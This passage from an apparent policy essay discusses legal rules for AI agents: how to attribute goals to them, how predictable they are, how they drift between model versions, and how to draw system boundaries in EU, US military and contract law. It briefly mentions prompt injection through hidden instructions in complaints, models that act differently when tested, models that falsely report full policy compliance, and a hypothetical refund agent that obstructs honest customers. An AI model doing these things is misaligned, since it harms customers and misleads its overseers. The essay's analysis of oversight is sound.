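Some researchers would reject the question of what the refund agent's goal was. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that describing language models as pursuing goals of their own is a category mistake. The argument depends on what commitment requires. If a clerk says "I'm trying to cut fraud", colleagues can challenge the clerk's methods, hold the clerk to that aim and impose penalties. An agent can produce the same sentence, but the people who read and use it decide whether it is correct and bear the responsibility.

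Fenoglio argues that better models wouldn't change this, because the difference lies in the system's place in human practices, not its abilities. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a place.

*Mind the Gap* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a language model predicts the next piece of text, and so doesn't really weigh options or form intentions. This argument is weaker, because saying that a chess program "is protecting its queen" helps an opponent predict its next move, even though the program only does arithmetic.

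The rival view is that a system's goals are whatever best explains its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance: we treat something as if it had beliefs and goals, and see how well this predicts what it does. On this view, a system's goals don't have to depend on any hidden fact about its inner life.

Both "less fraud" and "fewer refunds" could explain the refund agent's longer form. An investigator could test which goal the agent is pursuing by offering it a tool that checks parcel tracking, which would catch more false claims but also speed up honest refunds. An agent pursuing less fraud should use the tool, while one pursuing fewer refunds should avoid it. The test might be inconclusive, for example if the agent used the tool but kept the five-day wait.

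This approach also attributes a simple goal to the thermostat, as Dennett accepted. A law that relied on it would need a threshold for goal-directedness, and some researchers have tried to supply one using mathematical measures.

The two views lead to different statutes. If talk of an agent's goals is a mistake, a statute shouldn't mention a system's objectives. It should refer to the instructions a particular person gave, the permissions that person granted and the results. Fenoglio similarly treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as a matter of constraints within human institutions. Courts could check the retailer's instructions and permissions in its records, and the retailer couldn't shift the blame to its software. But the only instruction in the records would be "reduce fraudulent refunds", so the law would need a separate rule about results to protect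 the 370 honest customers.

If goals are the best explanation of behaviour, a statute could require the retailer to find out which outcome its agent pursues and compare it with the instruction. This could expose the problem with the form before many customers gave up, but it would require tests and expert witnesses, and the retailer's expert could argue that "less fraud" explains the evidence equally well.

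A legislature can use parts of both, because whether an agent can bear responsibility is a separate question from whether a goal predicts its behaviour. Engineers say that a missile seeks heat without holding the missile responsible for what it hits. A law could likewise hold the retailer responsible for everything its agent does and still require a test like the one with the tracking data before the agent may edit the refund form.

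## Predictability and foreseeability

A test of the refund agent's goals is useful only if it predicts how the agent will behave once it can edit the real form. Many rules also depend on prediction. Some would ban systems whose behaviour people can't predict, and others hold people responsible for harm they should have foreseen.

### What the rules expect people to foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, makes the strictest demand. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. One of the ICRC's concerns is machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation. The UN draft contains a similar prohibition.

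The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user can't know the exact target, time or place in advance. In the ICRC's view, the user must still ensure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, taking into account all "reasonably foreseeable" changes before the strike. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits that reduce the number of possible outcomes. Its paper leaves out decision support systems, so a planning agent that unpredictably nominates targets for an officer to approve would fall outside its analysis.

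The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires developers to show through testing that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must test it again after later changes.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use specified by its provider, the company that puts it on the market. This includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must look for risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

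These terms fit a language agent loosely. If a provider describes the purpose as "helping staff manage customer accounts", almost anything the refund agent does falls within that purpose. Nobody was misusing the agent when it made the refund form longer. A customer who hides an instruction in a complaint probably is misusing the agent, and the provider could foresee that kind of attack without foreseeing its wording.

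The Act's definition of an AI system also mentions "adaptiveness", which recital 12 explains as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. It is unclear whether an agent that stores notes for later tasks has this capacity, since its model stays the same. The answer rarely matters, because under the definition a system "may" adapt but doesn't have to.

Negligence law requires less detailed foresight. A person generally owes compensation only for a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, but the exact sequence of events need not be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him severely. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even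 though an explosion was not. The retailer might likewise have failed to foresee a five-day wait on its refund form, but anyone who tells an agent to cut refund fraud can foresee that honest customers may lose refunds.

### Four kinds of prediction

A person can predict a system's next action, its route through a task, the final outcome, or how often it will cause harm over many runs.

| What one predicts | Example for the refund agent | What could make the prediction wrong |
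|---|---|---|
| Next action | It will search for accounts with more than five refunds | Random sampling, a reworded instruction |
| Route | It will search, read order histories and then close accounts | A small difference in an early step |
| Final outcome | Fraud will fall and honest customers will keep their accounts | Hidden text that redirects the agent |
| Rate of harm | It will wrongly close fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the accounts it checks | A new tool or model |

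A thermostat is predictable in all four ways, so a rule that requires only "predictable" behavior works well enough for it. The crew of a homing missile may not know how its fins will turn next, but they know which tank they fired at, and test firings show how often such missiles miss. A language agent can be fairly predictable in one way and not in another, so a rule for agents has to specify which kind of prediction it requires.

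Random sampling mostly affects the next action. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually chooses partly at random. The refund agent might search for accounts with more than five refunds in one run and more than four in the next, so a customer with exactly five could lose an account by chance. Engineers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic and differences between hardware can still change the result (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*). Tools may also return different answers from one run to the next. Each answer becomes part of the text for the next round, so a small early difference can change the agent's later actions.

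Wording can have a similar effect. A manager who types "stop people abusing refunds" probably means the same thing as one who types "reduce fraudulent refunds", but the agent may start with a different search.

*Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes an agent's resistance to rewording from its resistance to faulty tools, changed surroundings and deliberate attacks. The distinction matters for prediction because an attacker chooses text to make the agent do something unexpected. Watching the agent handle a thousand ordinary complaints does little to help predict how it will handle one that contains a hidden instruction.

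An agent's tools can also change after testing. When the engineer connected the payment tool at 3:00, the agent gained a way to cause harm that earlier tests could not have measured.

### Errors over a hundred steps

Small error rates make long tasks hard to predict. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 37% if each step is 99% reliable and about 90% if each is 99.9% reliable.

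*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest task an agent can complete with a chance of success *s* as roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the agent's reliability on each step. An agent with 99% reliability has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% reliability has an even chance of completing 693. A short test can easily miss this difference. An inspector who checks 100 separate steps would expect one error from the first agent and probably none from the second, but the first agent could also make no errors.

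Real agents don't fit these assumptions. An error doesn't always ruin the task, because an agent can notice a failed search and repeat it. Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came up. The models became less accurate as the task went on, and they made even more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps. Models that reason before answering largely avoided the effect of the planted errors.

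A step can also be harder when it belongs to a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model 100 chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result fed into the next calculation. The model attempted each chain eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the same first 24 steps. It got all of those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. If steps had a fixed chance of success, the two figures should have been about the same. In a further experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain most of the drop. A real agent's work differs from chained arithmetic, but the experiment suggests that a retailer shouldn't assume a short trial predicts even the beginning of a longer job.

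Researchers disagree about how an agent's failure rate behaves across tasks of different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data fairly well. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026 and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded from newer analysis that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues.

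Zhao shows that such data can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others but each has a constant failure rate, the overall failure rate appears to fall, because the agents that get far are mostly working on easier tasks.

This disagreement matters for any rule that requires high reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. It had too little data to estimate task lengths confidently at success rates such as 95%. According to Ord, two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. A regulator who required 99% reliability on four-hour tasks couldn't confirm it by extrapolating from these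 curves, and would have to test agents on many tasks of that length.

### How much agents vary between runs

Researchers can measure consistency by giving an agent the same task several times. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models.

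The agents were more consistent in which tools they used than in the inputs they gave them. Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, relative to the length of the longer sequence. The average similarity was 0.87, where 1 means identical. The inputs had an average overlap of 0.69, or 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks. The final written answers matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases.

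Most variation in inputs was harmless. An agent might search for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, and such differences didn't predict whether it succeeded. Variation in the sequence of tools mattered more. Agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where the sequences were most alike, compared with 61.2% where they were less alike. Inputs matter more for the refund agent, because one sets the threshold for suspicious refunds and another specifies the account to close. Two runs could call the same tools in the same order and close different people's accounts.

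The largest of these studies, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is more worrying. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks that often required web browsing and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. It ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

One measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, but only 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The measure is useful for regulation because it separates two agents that are both right 90% of the time, one that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and one that fails on a different tenth each time. An owner can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this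 for the second.

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low across all the models, and that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose steadily. Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. For GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives scores of 0.845 for the mix and 0.731 for the order. Rewording the instructions sharply reduced several models' accuracy on the research tasks, but most of the best models handled it well on the airline tasks. Nearly all the models handled failed tool calls and renamed data fields well.

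The results also depended heavily on the task. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports 62.8% accuracy and an overall consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, but 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. A certificate of predictability for the model alone would hide that gap. The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark and didn't test hostile text. The models came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may understate how consistent the best agents are now.

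Other evidence suggests that agents are less erratic. Zhao cites earlier research which found that, in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have done so. A trial run on a task therefore helps predict the next run on the same task. This is probably compatible with the Princeton results, because METR's tasks range from very easy to very hard and agents are most consistent at those extremes.

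Training can also make agents more consistent. Abichandani and colleagues rewarded models for behaving similarly when restarted from the same point. This reduced variation between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to half. A rule could therefore reasonably require more consistency than today's agents show, although an agent can be consistently wrong.

### When the model changes

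All these measurements describe a particular version of an agent. The retailer may later switch to a newer model while keeping the same instructions, memory and tools. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang and Hsu, 2026) studied such switches in 5,760 test runs across 12 regulated fields, using three open models. Some but not all switches significantly changed the agents' decisions. Every model reported full compliance with the policy, so asking the agent would not have revealed the difference.

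A model can also change without the retailer's knowledge, because some model names refer to whatever version the supplier currently offers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5 under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

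A model's behaviour may change even when its name should refer to a fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. An effect that was strong across eight runs in May 2026 was absent from eight identical runs in June. The researchers infer that the supplier updated the model without announcing it, but this is a single case and they couldn't inspect the supplier's systems. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. Random sampling could explain that result as well as a model update could.

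A company can check for such changes by running both versions on the same old cases. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests on which the two versions reach different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If the retailer replayed 400 refund cases and 24 came out differently, the share would be 6%. The retailer would also need to know how often the old version's outcome changes when it is given the same case again. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, rerunning the same version produced a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so a 6% difference might be only ordinary variation.

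This check finds changes only in the cases it replays. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that no single warning sign reliably identifies which individual answers an update will make worse. The retailer could learn that about 6% of decisions will change without knowing which customers will be affected. Models also often distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

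The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, which can include a change that the provider didn't plan for and that affects compliance. But someone has to notice the change first, and the company that sells the refund system may not be the one that updates the model.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

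Even with perfect records and a stable model, people cannot fully predict the actions of a system that is better than they are at a task. The standard example in agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what agents and goals are, is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted each of its moves in their heads, they could have played as well as it did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who builds a superhuman chess program must give up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided.

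Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they could predict that it would usually win. Arbital's term for this is *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes more capable, people become less sure of its next action but more sure of the final outcome.

A thought experiment shows that predicting a program's moves is different from predicting the outcome of its game. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer is equally unsure about either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the observer has probably missed something good about it, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

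A rule that required people to predict the next action would treat these two programs alike. It would also become harder to satisfy as systems improved, and could exclude a system because it was better at the task than its inspectors. A rule about outcomes would distinguish between the two programs, so it seems better, at least for chess.

The argument is harder to apply to the refund agent. Chess has one known goal and no bystanders, so the prediction "it will win" covers nearly everything that matters. An inspector could correctly predict that the agent would reduce fraudulent refunds and still not foresee that 370 honest customers a week would give up on the new form. Greater skill makes it easier to predict that an agent will reach its goal, but not how it will affect other people.

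Surprises are also harder to interpret, because a clerk who sees only the agent's action can't tell whether there was a good reason for it. When the agent ignored the kettle buyers, it had detected something that a hurried clerk might have missed, much as Deep Blue would. When it flagged a customer who had returned six of sixty orders, its action was closer to one of RandomBlue's moves.

Arbital accepts that the argument can fail in very simple, closed settings, where people may already know the best action. A regulator could reasonably require an agent's next action to be predictable if its only job were to pay refunds from a fixed price list, but that job would hardly need a language model.

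### Rates of harm and permitted scope

Defenders of existing law can reply that it already copes with unpredictable agents, because people are unpredictable. Nobody can say exactly what a lorry driver or a bank clerk will do on a given day. The law tries to keep the rate of harm low through licences and training, and it limits what each person may do. A driver needs the right class of licence, and a clerk might need a manager's signature for refunds above £200.

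Some industries set maximum failure rates for machines. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. They suggest that organisations could similarly set minimum scores for agents before letting them do real work, and think the standards should be higher for agents that act without human review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing agents over repeated runs, against minimum results fixed in advance. It keeps the measures separate, so an agent couldn't make up for breaking rules by finishing more tasks.

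This approach avoids the problem with chess moves, but it takes a lot of testing. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in *n* independent runs, a regulator can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. To show that the refund agent wrongly closes fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the accounts it checks, the retailer would need about 3,000 checks with no wrongful closures. If the model then changed, the retailer would have to repeat much of this testing.

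A simple failure rate also counts all failures equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. One refund agent might send a clumsy apology once in a thousand runs, while another publishes a customer's bank details just as often. A rule therefore needs separate limits for serious harms, which are the hardest to measure because they are rare.

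The comparison between agents and people is weakest when many copies of an agent run at once. Clerks have different habits, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next, but a thousand copies of the same agent could all follow the same hidden instruction on the same afternoon. The retailer could not have predicted this from last year's average error rate, even if it had measured that rate carefully. A clerk may also be careful for fear of losing the job, and it isn't clear that anything similar restrains an agent.

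Limits on scope deal better with such surprises because they don't require predicting what the agent will do. If the scaffold caps each payment at £20 and allows at most 100 a day, the retailer can't lose more than £2,000 a day through that tool, even if an attacker takes over the agent. Account closures are harder to limit because an account might hold £3 of store credit or £3,000. The scaffold could restrict the agent to accounts without credit, or suspend accounts for a week before closing them. These limits would make the worst outcome easier to foresee while leaving the agent free to choose how to do its task.

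Military law leaves less room for arguments based on error rates. A commander can't justify an unlawful strike by showing that the planning agent makes fewer mistakes than human officers. The ICRC wants the commander to have considered every possible strike in advance, so its position is closer to a limit on scope than the word "predict" suggests. A commander who restricts the agent to enemy tanks on an empty stretch of road until 6 a.m. can do this fairly well without knowing how the agent will choose among them. If the order covers "vehicles supporting this unit" and the road runs through a town, the commander would also have to foresee how the agent will classify a bakery's lorry.

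## System boundaries and delegation between agents

A limit on what an agent may do works only if everyone agrees what counts as the agent. Suppose the retailer caps its refund agent's payments at £2,000 a day, and the agent starts five subagents that can also make payments. If the scaffold applies the cap to each subagent separately, they can pay out £10,000 a day. Legal definitions of autonomy have a similar problem, because whether a "system" is autonomous can depend on what the system includes.

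### Five boundaries for one refund agent

Suppose a clerk must approve every account closure. The same agent looks more or less autonomous depending on where an inspector draws the line.

| What counts as the system | What it does without a person | Is it autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Turns one text into another when the scaffold calls it | Hardly, since it can't act |
| The model and scaffold | Plans the work and requests tool calls for hours | Yes, but it only makes requests |
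| The model, scaffold and tools | Searches records, but waits for the clerk before closing an account | For searches, but not for closures |
| One subagent | Takes a task from software and returns names to software | Yes |
| The retailer, including its staff | Nothing, because the clerk is part of it | The question stops making sense |

Each row describes the agent accurately. A customer who has lost an account will treat the whole retailer as one actor, while the model's supplier would probably prefer the top row.

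With older machines, drafters could mostly ignore the problem of deciding where a system's boundary lies. A missile's seeker, fins and warhead are built into one casing, and the crew is outside it. The parts of a language agent can run on different computers and belong to different companies, and the agent can add parts during a task by starting subagents.

### A planning agent that carries no weapon

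A military planning agent that directs armed drones counts as part of a weapon only if the agent and the drones form one system. The U.S. Department of Defense would have good grounds to deny that they do, because its Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, however autonomous they are.

These exclusions make sense for simple cases, since a drone that only takes photographs shouldn't need approval from three senior officials, but they work less well for an agent that can choose its methods. If the planning agent keeps the road open by hacking the pumps at an enemy fuel depot, the cyberspace exclusion could apply even if the agent chose the depot. If it sends drones instead, the Pentagon could say that the agent is software on a headquarters server and not a weapon system.

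The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which has long been one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that the planning agent is related equipment, because the drones have nothing to attack without it. But the definition also includes personnel, so the officer is part of the system too. It describes what an army has to buy and staff, and was never meant to separate the machine from the people who control it.

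The boundary also affects who counts as an operator, which the directive defines as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. If the planning agent is outside the weapon system, an officer using the agent's screen operates neither and so is not an operator. That officer could study twelve vehicles for an hour and choose four, and on a strict reading no operator would have selected the targets. A reviewer would surely accept the officer's choice as an operator's, but doing so treats the agent's screen as part of the weapon system.

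Where the system boundary is drawn can also affect whether an update requires a new review. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Replacing the planning agent's language model could trigger that review if the agent is inside the boundary, but if it is outside, headquarters could replace the part that picks the targets without affecting the weapon's approval.

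Just Security suggests that autonomy may in future lie mainly in a mesh of connected platforms, which would challenge any policy about individual weapon systems.

### The CSIS proposal to count command software

CSIS proposes counting command software as itself an autonomous weapon system. Its definition would cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by a human operator, whether that agent is part of a munition or is the software that commands one.

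The argument starts from the directive's test, which concerns the human's role in targeting, not what the weapon is made of. Command software can do what the test describes, and CSIS expects it to do so soon with no human in the loop. A definition that covers only the drone would then leave out the software that makes the decision to strike. CSIS adds that the June 2026 memorandum treats AI as a layered "technology stack" and requires AI systems themselves, not only munitions, to be controllable.

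Ukraine is the main example. Its forces use about 400 types of drone, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war. Battlefield software called Delta helps coordinate Ukraine's drones by combining sensor reports, streaming video and keeping the drones out of each other's way. CSIS wants the United States to build a shared command layer for all its armed services and start experimenting with autonomy now, rather than slow such software down.

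One objection is that the proposal would cover ordinary planning tools, because CSIS says the directive would apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that schedules fuel deliveries affects which drones can fly, and a program that manages airspace may hold one drone back and send another, so the actions of both can lead to a kill. Reviewing such programs would leave senior officials little time for the unusual systems that the review was meant to catch.

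This objection defeats the broad description but not the proposed definition, because a fuel scheduler doesn't select or engage targets. The definition has narrower problems. A planning agent never fires anything, so the definition would have to specify that ordering a drone to strike counts as engaging. The definition also covers any system "capable" of acting without an operator. An agent that only ranks twelve vehicles for an officer could be capable of sending the drones too, if just one setting in the scaffold prevents it from doing so.

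It is also unclear who would submit the software for review. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building or buying their own command software, and CSIS wants an Army surveillance drone to be able to direct a Navy munition that is closer to the target. Under the directive, each service submits its own weapons for approval. If Army software picks the target and a Navy munition hits it, each service could have tested its own part properly without anyone testing the two together.

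### What "functionally integrated" would have to mean

The UN draft comes closer to covering command software, since it describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The chair of the talks added "functionally" to the current text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The word suggests that the components needn't share a casing, but the definition doesn't specify how closely they must work together.

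A legal definition could count every component that exchanges data with the weapon as part of the system, but this would include navigation satellites and the weather service. It could instead count only the components that a manufacturer sells together, but a government could then avoid the definition by buying its drones from one company and its planning agent from another.

A better reading would count a component as part of the system if its output determines what the weapon attacks, without a person choosing in between. The planning agent would be part of the system because it sends drones directly to the targets it nominates. The weather service would not, because it doesn't name targets, although its storm warnings may prevent some attacks.

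This reading has two drawbacks. First, the planning agent may be connected to the drones for only one night, so a legal review at the time of purchase could miss the combination. Second, an officer who accepts forty nominations with one click before the drones act has still formally made a choice, so a well-drawn system boundary can't make up for a weak test of human selection.

Diplomats have time to settle the wording. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version of the draft, dated June 5, 2026. Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that states failed to agree on a treaty mandate in November and decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status.

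### Models, systems, providers and deployers in Europe

The EU's AI Act explicitly distinguishes between an agent's model and the system that contains it. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes a model as a mathematical function, *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), which turns an input *x* into an output *y* using numbers *θ* adjusted by training. A system adds what the model needs to do anything, such as an interface and connections to other software. By this definition, the refund agent is a system and the language model is one of its components. When an agent runs on another company's model, separate duties therefore apply to the model and the system, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out.

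The Act then assigns duties by role. A provider puts a model or system on the market, or puts a system into use, under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a software company sells the refund agent, that company is the system's provider and the retailer is its deployer. If the retailer builds the agent for its own use, it has both roles. In either case, the language model has its own provider.

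A retailer that adds a tool to its agent doesn't become a provider of the model. Hacker and Holweg explain that becoming one normally requires changing the model itself, using roughly a third of the computing power used in its original training. But a tool can change what the system is for. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises documents until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so whoever makes this change to a purchased agent takes on a provider's duties.

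The new provider may lack the information to fulfil its obligations. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an amendment that EU lawmakers adopted in June 2026 requires the system's original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. Before the amendment, Hacker and Holweg warned that negotiators had dropped model providers from this duty to cooperate. A separate rule requires model providers to supply some information to companies that build on their models. Still, a retailer could have to give regulators information about training data that only the model's provider has.

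The company behind a tool may have no role under the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues find that outside toolmakers are not providers of models or systems, so the Act relies mainly on their contracts with the companies that use the tools. If a courier's tracking tool wrongly reports parcels as delivered, the refund agent may mark honest customers as liars, but the Act would impose few or no direct obligations on the courier.

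Unlike a tool, another company's agent may change legal category when an agent uses it. Suppose the retailer's staffing agent has 200 job applications to deal with, finds a document-comparison agent that another company offers online, and asks it to pick the best ten applicants. The comparison agent is a general-purpose system, and it now has a high-risk use that no person at either company chose. The retailer might not learn of this until it receives the invoice, but a regulator would probably still hold it responsible because its agent placed the request.

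The other company's position depends on when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk, which is unsettled. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, would treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. Hacker and Holweg had argued in April that having a general purpose isn't enough to make a system high-risk, because the Act's rule for people who put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would be pointless if every such system were already high-risk. The argument is good but not decisive, because under the draft the rule would still apply to customers who ignore a provider's exclusion.

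*Mind the Gap* calls provider and deployer "two rigid roles" that leave no clear way to attribute liability for what such combinations do. Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, its external actions and the people whose rights are affected, not on its internal architecture. The provider's basic task is to list all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The comparison agent would belong on that list whether or not anyone called it part of the system. But a provider can list only the agents it knows about, so this works only if the scaffold restricts the staffing agent to an approved set.

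Hacker and Holweg also consider a new category for general-purpose agents that many companies build on, such as one that evaluates people for jobs, university places and medical triage. Regulating such an agent once, at the source, would save every customer from repeating the same tests. The main counterargument is that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already covers. That seems right about an agent's abilities but less convincing about delegation, because the scaffold largely determines which subagents exist and what they may do with each other's output.

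### Electronic agents in contract law

Contract law avoids most of these questions by attributing what software does to the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), written in 1999 and enacted by nearly every US state, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to one without review by an individual. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

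E-SIGN, a federal law from 2000, has a similar definition but counts only review at the time of the action, so a manager's approval of the agent's plan that morning would not change the classification. Under E-SIGN, courts cannot reject a contract merely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, took the same approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as their own law. The parties to a contract can agree how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they haven't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. The model law also offers a rule for unexpected actions. When the retailer's agent orders 30,000 kettles from a supplier that usually sells it 300, for example, the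 supplier can't rely on the order if the retailer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier should have realised this.

Attributing an agent's actions to the company it acts for works well when agents delegate to one another. If the retailer's agent commissions another company's agent, which buys data from a third company, the retailer owes the second company and the second owes the third. Nobody has to decide which software was autonomous or where one system ended and the next began.

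The retailer is bound whether or not a person approves the order, which also removes the incentive to add a meaningless approval click. If a clerk reviews the kettle order, the software may no longer be an electronic agent, but the order still binds the retailer because the clerk works there. Misclassifying the software therefore does little harm. Under data protection law or the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, an approval click can remove a duty.

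These laws only determine whom a contract binds. They don't address whether a person should have decided which customer lost an account, and they don't help someone who never dealt with the agent's owner.

### From an approved plan to a bread lorry

The military planning agent is an example of a whole chain of delegation. Suppose an officer approves a written plan at 9 p.m. to stop supplies from reaching an enemy unit near the road until 6 a.m., within a marked area. The orchestrator splits the plan into two tasks.

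An analysis subagent receives the instruction "list vehicles supplying this unit". It reads 140 sightings and returns the coordinates of nine parked vehicles, including a lorry from a bakery in town whose driver is asleep in the cab. A dispatch subagent receives the coordinates with the instruction "send one drone to each", and the drones fly there and strike.

| Link | What it contributes | How its owner could describe it |
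|---|---|---|
| Officer | Approves the purpose, area and time | Human judgment over the use of force |
| Orchestrator | Turns the plan into two instructions | Planning software that carries no weapon |
| Analysis subagent | Picks nine vehicles from 140 sightings | Decision support that identifies potential targets |
| Dispatch subagent | Sends a drone to each vehicle | Software that follows a list and selects nothing |
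| Drones | Strike the coordinates they receive | Semi-autonomous weapons, intended for targets that a person selects |

Each description is defensible, yet no human chose the driver, or even the lorry. The officer never saw the list of nine, and the dispatch subagent never received the 140 sightings. The important change happened in the handover between the two subagents, and nobody had the task of making it. The analysis subagent produced a list of potential targets, and the dispatch subagent received the same list as targets to strike.

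Having a human supervise every subagent wouldn't necessarily help. One soldier might watch the analysis subagent to make sure it keeps running, while another watches the dispatch subagent for drones on a collision course. Neither soldier would have been asked whether a bakery's lorry was a lawful target.

If the whole chain is one system, it is autonomous under both the US directive and the UN draft, because it selects and engages targets without further intervention once the officer has activated it. The directive doesn't endorse the chain, because it requires an operator to have selected a semi-autonomous weapon's targets. But its reviews apply to weapon systems. The office that buys the drones can document how it intends people to use them, and the office that runs the planning software can say it has no weapon to review.

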